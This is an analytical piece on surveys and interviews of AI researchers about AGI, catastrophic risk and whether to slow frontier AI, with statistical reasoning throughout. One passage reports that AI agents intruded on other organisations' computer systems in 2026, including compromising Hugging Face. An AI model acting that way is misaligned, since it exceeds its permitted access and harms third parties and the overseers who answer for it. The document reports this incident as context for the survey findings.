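Russell gave two reasons for his own doubts. The first was that results had become disappointing. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, quotes him as saying that the benefits of conventional scaling had visibly "plateaued" about a year earlier. The second was how the systems work. Russell told Live Science that current methods all train large "feedforward circuits", in which information passes through a network only from input to output. He thinks such circuits represent many concepts inefficiently. They must become enormous to approximate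 a concept, almost like a giant table of memorised answers, and gaps remain between the entries. He cited Go programs that play at a superhuman level yet lose to ordinary players who exploit such gaps.

Researchers can doubt scaling and still worry about AI risk. Russell, for example, thought the companies were on the wrong path to AGI, but he also co-chaired the chapter that argues people could lose control of it.

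Seventy-nine percent of respondents agreed that public perceptions of AI didn't match the reality of research, but panel members disagreed about how they were wrong. Brooks told Gizmodo that people accepted the hype too readily in public discussion. Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia said that most people, including AI researchers, underestimated the best systems, and that perceptions lagged a year or two behind the technology. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, also on the panel, expected many AI start-ups to fail and a few to be wildly successful.

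Respondents judged only whether scaling would produce AGI, but some headlines presented the 76% figure as a claim that AI had reached a "dead end". A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect larger models to become far more useful, or expect AGI to arrive soon by another route.

These opinions date from early 2025 at the latest, before OpenAI released GPT-5. By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so Russell's talk of a plateau now looks wrong. The survey's forecast is harder to judge, because "current approaches" was ambiguous even at the time. Developers had begun to train "reasoning" models, which use more computing power to work through a problem before they answer. One respondent might have counted this as a current approach and another as the kind of new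 idea that scaling lacked.

The definition of AGI is a similar problem. Johnson describes a commentary in *Nature* in which four academics at the University of California, San Diego, argue that human-level machine intelligence has already arrived. A respondent with a stricter definition could look at the same systems and think the 2025 scepticism is still justified.

AAAI continued the discussion after the survey. UMBC's *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) announced a public AAAI webinar for June 2025 featuring Russell, Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, with Rossi as moderator. A video discussion from AAAI with the same four people followed in December.

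According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of the field, whether scaling is enough to reach AGI is still arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. Some sceptics, according to the review, take the stronger view that current systems may be unable even to invent the new designs that AGI would require. If current systems can't become AGI but can help invent those designs, someone who opposed a halt in early 2025 because AGI seemed remote could have been right to doubt scaling and still have much less time than they expected.

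## The 2026 survey with a majority for slowing or stopping, and other questionnaires

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents preferred slower AI progress, and in the 2025 AAAI survey, 70% opposed halting AGI research. On 7 November 2026, Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, which looks like a reversal. According to the headline, they were also alarmed about catastrophic risk and about self-improving systems, meaning AI that helps to build better AI.

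Sandle takes this new majority as a sign that unease about the pace is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners", though that was already true in 2023, when the figure was 35%.

Sandle's summary of the result gives the majority only as "more than half", which could mean 51% or 65%. It doesn't name the organiser or give the sample size, response rate or question wording, which readers need to judge how strong the evidence is. Even with a perfectly random sample, a pollster who finds 52% support needs about 2,400 answers to be 95% confident that most of the wider group agrees. At 55% the pollster needs about 380 answers, and at 60% about 90. If respondents selected themselves, no number of answers would justify that confidence.

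The finding shows that most AI researchers in one group want frontier development to slow down or stop. Without details of the sample and method, it is weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

### Other questions about speed and bans

A few other questionnaires have touched on the subject since 2023. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest, a University College London (UCL) survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. The respondents worked in industry, academia and government in more than 90 countries, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

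The UCL team asked AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded that existential threats were not most researchers' main worry. This can be consistent with the alarm that Sandle reported, because people answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction could still answer "misinformation", because it is already happening.

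The UCL survey also seems to have asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. In April 2025, Tech Brew published figures that appear to come from this survey. Four in ten researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, 29% said it should, and about three in ten took neither side.

Almost everyone who wants slower progress should oppose developing AI "as quickly as possible", but people who are happy with the current speed, or want only a little more, could oppose it too. The 40% who opposed it is therefore roughly an upper limit on support for a slowdown in this sample, which suggests that UCL's respondents, like those of AI Impacts, had no majority for slowing AI as a whole.

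However, the UCL survey's low response rate is a serious weakness. AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its own methods puts it at 4%, compared with 15% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The *FAQ* also criticises the UCL team for being unclear about how it chose whom to invite, for apparently excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires and for reporting no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. AI Impacts was defending its own work against a rival survey, but the difference in response rates is large. If the 96% who didn't reply favoured the fastest possible development by only half a percentage point, that would cancel out its opponents' 11-point lead among those who did.

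In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 American adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The survey asked about bans, but only on AI with subjective experience, which is the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view, as people do when they see a colour or feel pain.

Each respondent rated seven statements, drawn at random from fourteen, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). About 290 researchers therefore rated each statement, which gives the percentages for researchers a margin of error of roughly five or six points.

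| Statement about AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 17% agreed, 59% disagreed | 41% agreed, 31% disagreed |
| Governments should ban it | 66% disagreed | 31% agreed, 41% disagreed |
| Governments should regulate it immediately | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed | 66% agreed |
| Governments should never regulate it | 78% disagreed | 70% disagreed |
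| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 68% agreed | 85% agreed |

The researchers' average score was −0.91 for a government ban and +0.79 for safeguards now. Most rejected a ban, but even more (78%) disagreed that governments should never regulate. Since 41% agreed that governments should regulate immediately, at least 37%, apart from sampling error, rejected "never" without supporting immediate regulation. Many of them presumably wanted to wait until such systems were closer.

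These answers provide little evidence of researchers' views on the speed of AI progress. The median researcher saw a 1% chance that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 25% chance that it would exist by 2034, so a ban might have had little effect on current work. The statement about safeguards also did not specify the risks or who faced them. The answers are more useful as evidence of researchers' views on bans. Like the AAAI respondents who opposed a halt, most of these researchers disliked outright prohibition but wanted some protection. The 2026 majority for "slowing or stopping" frontier AI could include many people who would vote against a legal ban.

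AI Impacts does not appear to have published a later round of its survey, so its October 2023 question about the speed of AI progress has no direct follow-up.

### What the comparison can separate

The rise from 35% to more than half could reflect a change of opinion, a different group of respondents, a narrower question about frontier AI or a different set of answers. A little algebra shows why the two published results can't settle how much each contributed. Consider four shares of respondents:

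- A is the share of AI Impacts respondents who wanted slower progress in October 2023.
- B is the share who would have wanted it if AI Impacts had put the same question to the same kind of sample in November 2026.
- C is the share of the new survey's respondents who would have wanted it if they had answered the AI Impacts question.
- D is the share of the new survey's respondents who favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

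The total difference then splits into three parts:

D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C)

B − A is the change over time, C − B is the difference between the two groups of people, and D − C is the effect of the new question, including both its subject and its answer options. A is 34.7% and D is more than 50%, so the three parts add up to more than 15.3 percentage points. But nobody has measured B or C, so the whole difference could come from any one part. The change over time could also be negative, which means researchers could in principle have become less cautious while the reported share rose.

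A gap of 15.3 points would be within the usual margin of error only if the new survey had fewer than about 45 respondents. In a larger random sample, something other than chance must explain it.

### A change of opinion

If changes of opinion alone produced the new majority, about 23% of those who chose the current speed or faster in 2023 must have moved to "slower", assuming nobody moved the other way. A shift of that size is plausible given what happened in those three years.

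*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems during 2026. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Employees of the leading companies had called in July for ways to control the pace of AI development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the calls for moderation in September. Researchers surveyed that autumn had heard warnings from people with direct access to the strongest systems.

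Vincent Conitzer, who co-chaired the AAAI panel's chapter on ethics and safety, describes a related change among academics in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). He thinks they are still somewhat wary of speculating about the future, but that AI can already do so much that the argument no longer needs much speculation. He writes that it has become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't be able to do soon.

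In October 2026, Conitzer attended an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where most participants viewed self-improving AI as a bad development and the most urgent one to address. A safety organisation's event attracts worried people, so this doesn't show how common the view is. Conitzer also mentions researchers who expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon but seem to live as before, so expecting much more powerful AI evidently doesn't always make people want to do something about it.

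Some researchers may also have changed their answer because AI progress sped up, even though their view of how fast it should go stayed the same. The computer scientist Dawn Song, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that the pace of progress was accelerating. If she is right, someone who still wants the speed of October 2023 would now have to ask for a slowdown. This would still be a real increase in demand for a slowdown.

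### A different group of people

If opinion hadn't changed, 35% of researchers would still want slower progress. They would make up half of a survey's respondents if they were 1.86 times as likely as other researchers to answer. With an overall response rate of 4%, for example, this would happen if 5.7% of those who want a slowdown replied and 3.1% of the others did, a difference that hardly anyone would notice.

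People sometimes refuse a survey because of its subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that a former AAAI president declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey because of how it framed its questions. If many researchers who doubt extreme risks do the same, surveys about those risks will overstate concern. The AI Impacts invitation was vague, but one that mentioned catastrophe or self-improving AI would probably also attract more respondents who are worried.

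The choice of whom to invite could have the same effect. If 90% of AI safety researchers and 35% of other researchers want frontier development slowed, support in a sample would reach 50% once safety researchers made up 27% of it. The 90% figure is only an assumption, but the example shows that a mailing list with many safety specialists could produce a majority even if most people on it worked on something else.

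By contrast, this explanation would be much less convincing if the November survey used a list of conference authors. The mix of people surveyed is therefore the most important detail to check, and an organiser can easily document it by publishing the list's source and the number of invitations.

### Frontier AI or all AI

The November result concerns only frontier development, whereas the 2023 question covered all AI projects. The narrower scope probably increases support for slowing down, because a slowdown of all projects would include the respondent's own work, while a slowdown of frontier AI would mainly affect a few companies that most academics don't work for. Some academics would still be affected, such as those who use the companies' latest models in their research and would have to wait longer for better ones.

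The effect would not need to be very large. If 23% of the people who chose the current speed or faster for AI as a whole had also wanted slower frontier development, a question about frontier development would already have found about 50% in favor of slowing it in October 2023. The previous explanation requires the same fraction to have changed their minds, so the size of the rise doesn't favor either explanation. Testing them would require asking comparable samples both questions at the same time, which neither AI Impacts nor AAAI did.

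### Different answers to choose from

The AI Impacts question had no option to stop AI progress. Anyone in 2023 who wanted to stop it would have chosen one of the slower options, which already count towards the 35%, or "other". Adding all 29 "other" answers to the slower ones raises their share only to 37.5%, so the lack of a stop option lowered that share by less than three percentage points.

A "stop" option could also influence people who don't choose it. Many respondents avoid the ends of a scale, and when "stop" is one of the ends, "slow down" looks like a moderate choice. Leaving out a middle option would also affect the results. If the 27% who chose the current speed in the 2023 questionnaire had needed to pick a side, 57% of them would have had to pick "slower" for that side to reach half.

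Conditions stated in a question may affect answers even more. Respondents asked "Should frontier development slow down?" aren't told whether their own country would do so alone. Adding "if all major countries agreed" removes an important reason to say no, much as the AI Impacts instruction did in 2023.

Hendrix compared five national polls of the American public from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, and timing and sampling probably account for part of the 22-point spread. That spread is wider than the minimum gap of 15.3 points between the two surveys of researchers.

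Combining "slowing" with "stopping" also hides how many respondents want each. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, summarised its poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. If researchers are similar, nearly all of the November majority could want a slowdown rather than a stop. But more of them could also want a stop than a slowdown. If 30 of 100 researchers wanted to stop and 25 wanted to slow down, there would be a majority for "slowing or stopping" but not for either one alone.

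People who oppose a halt to AGI research can still want a slowdown, so the 2026 result is compatible with AAAI's 2025 survey even if nobody has changed their mind since. Only the comparison with AI Impacts' 2023 survey suggests a shift, because that survey offered slower speeds as options and most respondents chose something else.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) proposed asking American and Chinese AI experts which risks they saw and which remedies looked promising for each. It predicted many contradictory answers and no clear majority. The November result is consistent with this prediction, because people who want to slow AI down and people who want to stop it may disagree about almost every practical step. Chinese researchers' views would be valuable because an international slowdown would need China's cooperation.

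### What a repeated question would add

The most useful next step would be for AI Impacts, or anyone using its methods, to ask recent authors from the same six venues the 2023 question. That would give B, the missing share in the algebra above, and B − A would show how much researchers' answers had changed.

Repeating a survey also removes some kinds of bias from the measured change in opinion. If people who want a slowdown are more willing to take surveys, and this adds five percentage points to their share each time, then each result is five points too high but the difference between the two is correct. This works only if the bias stays the same, so the invitation, the payment and the list of venues would have to stay the same. Even then, news about AI incidents might have made worried researchers more willing to reply in 2026 than in 2023.

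With a new sample of 646, the team could easily detect a rise of 15 percentage points but might miss one of 4. With 646 people in each survey, the difference between shares of 35% and 50% has a margin of error of about 5.3 points.

The organisers could also test the wording by giving a random half of the respondents the 2023 question and the other half the November 2026 question. Both halves would come from the same population in the same month, so any difference beyond sampling error would come from the wording. They could split the sample further, asking one group about "frontier AI" and another about "all AI" with the same answer options, to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the options.

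However, the authors at a conference in 2025 differ from those in 2022 because researchers join and leave the field, so the average view could change even if no individual's did. To learn whether people have changed their minds, AI Impacts would need to ask the original respondents again. This would also measure the change more precisely, because only respondents who switched add to the uncertainty. If 20% of the 646 moved to "slower" and 5% moved away from it, the net rise of 15 points would have a margin of error of 3.7 points.

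Because the meaning of "current speed" changes over time, it would help to add to the old question by also asking respondents whether they would prefer progress at the rate of October 2023. Among those who chose "slower", this would distinguish people reacting to the acceleration since then from people who found even the 2023 rate too fast, which was a minority view at the time.

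## Why researchers who fear catastrophe may still want the current speed or faster

In October 2023 most respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave advanced AI at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most of those who answered the question about speed wanted AI to progress at the current rate or faster. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the results, calls it seemingly contradictory that respondents gave a 10% chance of extinction but didn't report "extreme" concern.

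Researchers can fear catastrophe and still want AI progress to continue at its current speed or faster if they think a slowdown would do little to reduce the danger, or that its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. The survey had no question about why respondents preferred a particular speed, so any account of their reasons has to draw on interviews and the wider debate.

### How many people held both views

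The survey asked all respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will eventually exist, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. AI Impacts reports that the average answer was 23% for "extremely good", 29% for "on balance good", 21% for "more or less neutral", 18% for "on balance bad" and 9% for "extremely bad".

In the preprint, Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 37.8% gave it at least 10%, and about one in ten gave it at least 25%. Yet 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The share giving the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance was 59% among respondents with more than 1,000 citations and 48% among those with 20 or more years in their field.

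In a summary of the survey, AI Impacts wrote that few respondents were confident optimists or pessimists. Of the 68.3% who leaned towards good outcomes, 48.4% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one, so 33% of all respondents held both views. Among everyone who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 57% leaned towards good outcomes.

Neither the preprint nor the journal article has a table that combines the answers on risk with the answers on speed, but the published shares set a minimum for the overlap, as they did for the AAAI answers: the two shares added together, minus 100%. The current-or-faster share was 65.3%, which gives these results:

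| Chance given to an extremely bad outcome | Share of respondents | Smallest possible overlap with current-or-faster | Overlap if the two answers were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 57.8% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
| At least 10% | 37.8% | 3.1% | 24.7% |

The true overlaps probably lie between the last two columns, because people who see more risk are presumably more likely to want a slowdown. Even at the minimum overlap, about 40% of those who saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome chose the current speed or faster.

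The calculation assumes that the people who answered the speed question had the same views on risk as the full sample. The team picked them at random, so any difference should be due to chance. Each minimum has a margin of sampling error of about four percentage points. Allowing for that, the overlap is still at least about 19% at the 5% threshold, but it could be zero at the 10% threshold.

The wording of the risk question also matters. Some respondents estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Of these, 51.4% gave at least 10%, which raises the minimum overlap from 3.1% to 16.7%. Others estimated the chance that AI advances would cause the same outcome in any way. Their median answer was 5%, against 10% for the first question, even though the broader event can't be less likely. Because the answers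 are inconsistent in this way, the exact thresholds don't deserve much trust.

In the survey, 57.8% of respondents put the risk at 5% or more, and 38.4% wanted AI to speed up. These shares add up to less than 100%, so everyone who wanted *faster* progress could have put the risk below 5%. If the two answers were unrelated, about 22% of respondents would have given both. The survey therefore shows that many worried researchers accepted the current speed, but not how many wanted to exceed it.

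Anyone could settle this with the anonymised data, since everyone who answered the speed question was also asked about outcomes. AI Impacts wrote in October 2025 that it had run another round in 2024 and would publish the results soon, which may allow a more recent comparison.

### What a 5% answer means

Some of these respondents may not have feared catastrophe very much. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who later served on the AAAI panel, told Scientific American that not every AI researcher accepts the question's premise that HLMI will eventually exist. A respondent who sees a 50% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, puts the overall risk at 2.5%. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Respondents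 faced with such a question might write "5%" just to say that they can't rule extinction out.

Other groups have given lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. They also cite a 2022 forecasting study in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Individual estimates vary far more. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero.

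In the 2023 survey, 55% of 671 respondents also said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 12% of respondents held that view and saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. These respondents could take the danger seriously and still distrust public calls for a slowdown.

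These doubts lower the estimate of how many researchers were deeply afraid. It is still puzzling that researchers who see even a 2% chance of human extinction would want AI progress to continue at its current speed or faster, because that is an enormous risk by the standards of any other industry.

### The size of the risk and the size of the reduction

A slowdown is worth having if it lowers the risk by enough to justify its cost. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe at the current speed, p₁ the chance after a slowdown, L the loss if catastrophe happens and C the cost of delay. Slowing down is then the better choice if

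(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

The comparison depends on how much a slowdown would reduce the risk, not on the size of the risk itself, p₀. Suppose two researchers both see a 10% risk at the current speed and think delay would forfeit 2% of what humanity stands to lose. A slowdown is then worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than two percentage points. If one researcher expects it to cut the risk to 6% and the other expects a cut only to 9.5%, the first will support it and the second will oppose it. Both would give the same answer to a survey that asked only about the level of risk.

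A person who is more worried about catastrophe can oppose a slowdown that a less worried person supports. Suppose one person thinks a slowdown would cut the risk from 5% to 2.5%, and another thinks it would cut the risk from 30% to 29%. The first expects a reduction of 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to justify slowing down, while the second expects only one point, which is too little.

The level of risk still limits how much a slowdown can help, because no policy can remove more risk than there is. Given the same harm from delay, a person who put the risk at 1% would never favour slowing down, however well it worked. This may explain why fear of catastrophe and support for a slowdown tend to go together in public debate, even though the first doesn't imply the second.

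A slowdown could also raise the probability of catastrophe, making p₁ higher than p₀, if it gave a reckless developer the lead or led to a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards. It would then be a mistake even if delay had no other downside. However, someone who thinks society needs more time to adapt to AI may see delay as a benefit even apart from its effect on the risk of catastrophe.

### How much delay costs

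About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's eight billion. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths. Delaying it by a year would then do as much harm to people alive today as adding 0.75 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the equivalent is 0.075 points. By this measure, a researcher who thinks a year of extra preparation would cut the risk by a whole point should accept the delay in either case. One who thinks it would cut the risk by a tenth of a point should accept the delay only if AI would prevent a tenth of the deaths, not all of them.

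The case for speed depends on whether future generations count equally with people alive today. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that, because the future could contain so many people, cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In a 2026 paper on the best timing for superintelligence, he takes the standpoint of people who are already alive. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive now will die without great advances in medicine. On that view even a high risk can be worth taking. But many versions of his model favour moving quickly until the system is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

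The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in a 2023 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*. In its simplest model, AI raises consumption by a rate g each year but also has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. People can use it for T years and then switch it off for good. Their well-being at a level of consumption c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here ū is a constant that reflects the value of being alive, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer. (When γ is 1, ln c replaces the second term.) The chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT), so the best choice of T makes e^(−δT) × u(c) as large as possible. It is worth continuing as long as

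u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g / δ

Jones sets the value of a year of life today at about 6 years of consumption. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the ratio of growth to risk is 10. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters relatively more, so the value of a year of life rises, and they should stop AI progress when it reaches 10.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
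|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

People who agree on everything about AI would therefore want to stop after two years, four or five years, or forty years, depending only on how they value extra wealth. Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lengthens lives, because longer lives don't lose their appeal the way extra consumption does.

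The model leaves out safety research, so it assumes that waiting doesn't make AI any safer. It is therefore more useful for explaining disagreements about whether to use a dangerous technology than about how quickly to develop it. There is also no sign that many AI researchers reason this way, and interviews are a better guide to their own reasons.

### What researchers said about limits on automated AI research

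*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and another four had previously. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and mainly covered AI systems that can do AI research and whether they could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster pace.

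Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen researchers said it magnifies other dangers, because faster progress brings them all closer. Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Although both worries are about speed, some of the researchers did not want firm limits.

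They didn't. Field and colleagues asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when an AI system crosses them. The researchers were divided on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw practical difficulties:

- A precise red line can miss the danger. A score on a particular test is easy to check, but a system might pass it harmlessly or become dangerous without passing it. A vaguer limit, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is closer to the real worry but hard to measure.
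- Governments would struggle to check compliance. One researcher at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare", and some thought that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.
- It is hard to choose the right moment. A former frontier researcher said that a limit set too early could hold back useful work, while one set too late would be useless.

Transparency was more popular. According to the study's abstract, almost all participants favoured measures based on it, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research they have automated and to disclose more about the systems they use only internally. In the body of the study, only five researchers clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, though several of them raised it without being asked. These findings are compatible because a person can want both transparency and fixed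 limits.

This is good evidence that researchers can fear rapid progress without supporting strict limits. It is weaker evidence about how fast they want progress to be, because the interviewers didn't ask them, and a red line doesn't require anyone to slow down until a system reaches it.

The group was also small and unusual. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and ended up with 25 participants. They found seven through publications on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They used Anthropic's Claude to sort some answers into categories, and only one person identified the themes in the transcripts. The counts are best treated as approximate, and the participants' arguments are more valuable than the counts.

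### The benefits of continuing

The simplest reason to keep going is that AI could do a lot of good. One frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that a limit based on a near-term ability might ban progress that turned out to be "not that big of a deal", and that such a ban could do active harm. In the 2023 survey, respondents on average gave good outcomes a 52% chance and bad ones 27%, which is consistent with this optimism.

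The best reply is that a slowdown mostly postpones benefits, whereas extinction would permanently end them. This reply is weaker for medicine than for general prosperity, because some patients would die before a delayed cure arrived. A slowdown could also exempt the systems that do the most good for the least risk, such as a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, which can help find new drugs but cannot run a company or develop its own successor.

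### How much time is left

Researchers who expect very advanced AI to take decades have less reason to slow down now. Much of the time gained would pass long before there were dangerous systems to study, and the benefits of today's weaker systems would arrive later. Researchers' combined forecast in 2023 was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and in the 2025 AAAI survey 76% of respondents doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI.

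Some of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed made similar points about automated research. Sixteen doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. A doctoral student argued that current language models couldn't produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because even experts can't tell in advance which ideas will do so. But only two of the 25 clearly rejected the possibility that AI could improve itself recursively.

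Researchers have often expected AI to take longer than it did, which weakens this argument. Between 2022 and 2023, the survey's forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. In 2023, respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI systems had solved several by late 2026.

Another drawback of waiting until the danger is close is that a slowdown could take years to arrange, because governments would need to agree on it, find ways to check it and train inspectors. A researcher who wants full speed now and a slowdown later should therefore support starting these preparations early. That position is fairly natural for someone who chose "current speed" in 2023, and it is close to what the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* later requested.

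### Rivals and enforcement

A slowdown that binds only some developers could increase the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a careful company's most advanced system would carry a 5% risk and a careless rival's would carry 20%. If the careful company slowed down and lost its lead, the risk could rise by as much as 15 percentage points, even if a worldwide slowdown would have reduced it.

Researchers gave this kind of reason when they told Field and colleagues that red lines would be hard to verify and enforce. It shouldn't have affected answers to the 2023 question about speed, because the wording excluded competition between rivals.

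Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, replied to the wider argument in a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She pointed out that people have often restrained technologies that offered large benefits. Examples include human cloning and some recombinant DNA experiments, on which biologists organised a moratorium in the 1970s. She also questioned whether AI is a race that anyone should want to win. If the first superintelligent system would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, even a selfish country gains nothing by building it first.

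That argument works only on rivals who believe in the danger. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there mostly considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies were more interested in making money from applications. If so, American companies may face less of a race than they think. But a government that sees little danger has little reason to sign an agreement to slow down.

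### Whether safety research needs more capable models

Some people oppose a pause because they think it would hold back safety research. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, made this case in a 2023 essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She argued that researchers learn to control AI by trying methods on real systems and seeing what goes wrong. Without new systems to test, they would have to rely more on theory, which had taught them much less. This view fits the AAAI panel's point that developers learned to guide AI with plain English only once they had large language models.

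Whether the argument succeeds depends on how much safety research slows down when AI progress does. Suppose safety researchers work at a rate s, and it takes t years to reach a dangerous level of capability. They will have done s × t units of work by then. Halving the speed of AI progress doubles t. If s stays the same, twice as much safety work will be done in time. If s also halves, because all useful safety work depends on the newest models, the total stays the same. If s falls by 30%, the total is 1.4 times as large.

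A pause lowers the total only if it slows safety research more than it slows capabilities. That seems unlikely while so many problems with existing systems remain unsolved. Grace and colleagues found that about 61% of those who answered a 2023 survey question thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Researchers could work on that problem for a long time without a larger model. Belrose's argument is stronger against a pause that also denies safety researchers access to the best existing models, or one that lasts until they have learned all they can from those models.

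### A build-up of unused computing power

Belrose and other critics of a pause also worry about what would happen when it ended. Chips would keep improving while developers waited, creating unused capacity usually called a "compute overhang". The first company to resume could then train a much larger model than anyone had before. Progress would come in one big jump instead of small steps that each leave time to notice problems.

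The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it would grow by 19% during a six-month pause, which is less than companies often add between one model and the next. During a five-year pause, it would grow to almost six times its starting level.

However, a long pause would slow the chip improvements that create the overhang, because AI companies would buy fewer chips and manufacturers would have less reason to build new factories. Governments could also raise the permitted size of models gradually after the pause. And the argument applies mainly to a complete stop, because companies that kept training larger models at a lower rate would use much of the new capacity as it arrived.

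Few respondents in 2023 probably chose the current speed to avoid an overhang, since the question had no option to stop. Field and colleagues also report no theme about an overhang from their interviews, although 11 researchers saw computing power as a possible limit on automated research and so had some reason to care about a stockpile of it.

### Harms that call for rules

Researchers may also worry most about problems that a slowdown wouldn't solve. The 2023 survey asked 1,345 people how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The percentages below are the shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme".

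| Scenario | Share |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Grace and colleagues ranked eleven AI scenarios by the share of respondents who were extremely concerned about them. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh, just behind bias that makes unjust situations worse. Respondents may still have thought such a catastrophe would be more terrible than the scenarios ranked above it, because the question didn't separate how bad a scenario would be from how likely it was. Some scenarios, such as the spread of false information, were already happening.

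Slowing frontier progress or halting AGI research would do little about fake videos. Labels, liability for harm and better moderation would help more. Taxes and welfare policy can reduce inequality at any speed of AI progress. Dietterich's comments to Scientific American are consistent with this view. He objected to the survey's focus on how much people should worry, and wanted careful analysis of the risks and policies to reduce them.

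But legislators need time to write good rules, especially when the technology keeps changing. The fear that AI would advance faster than regulation and public understanding came up in 17 of the 25 interviews. Engineered viruses are a different case because the danger depends on what the strongest models can do. Delaying those models would give governments time to improve vaccines and control the sale of genetic material before the knowledge to make such viruses became widely available.

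### Careers and culture

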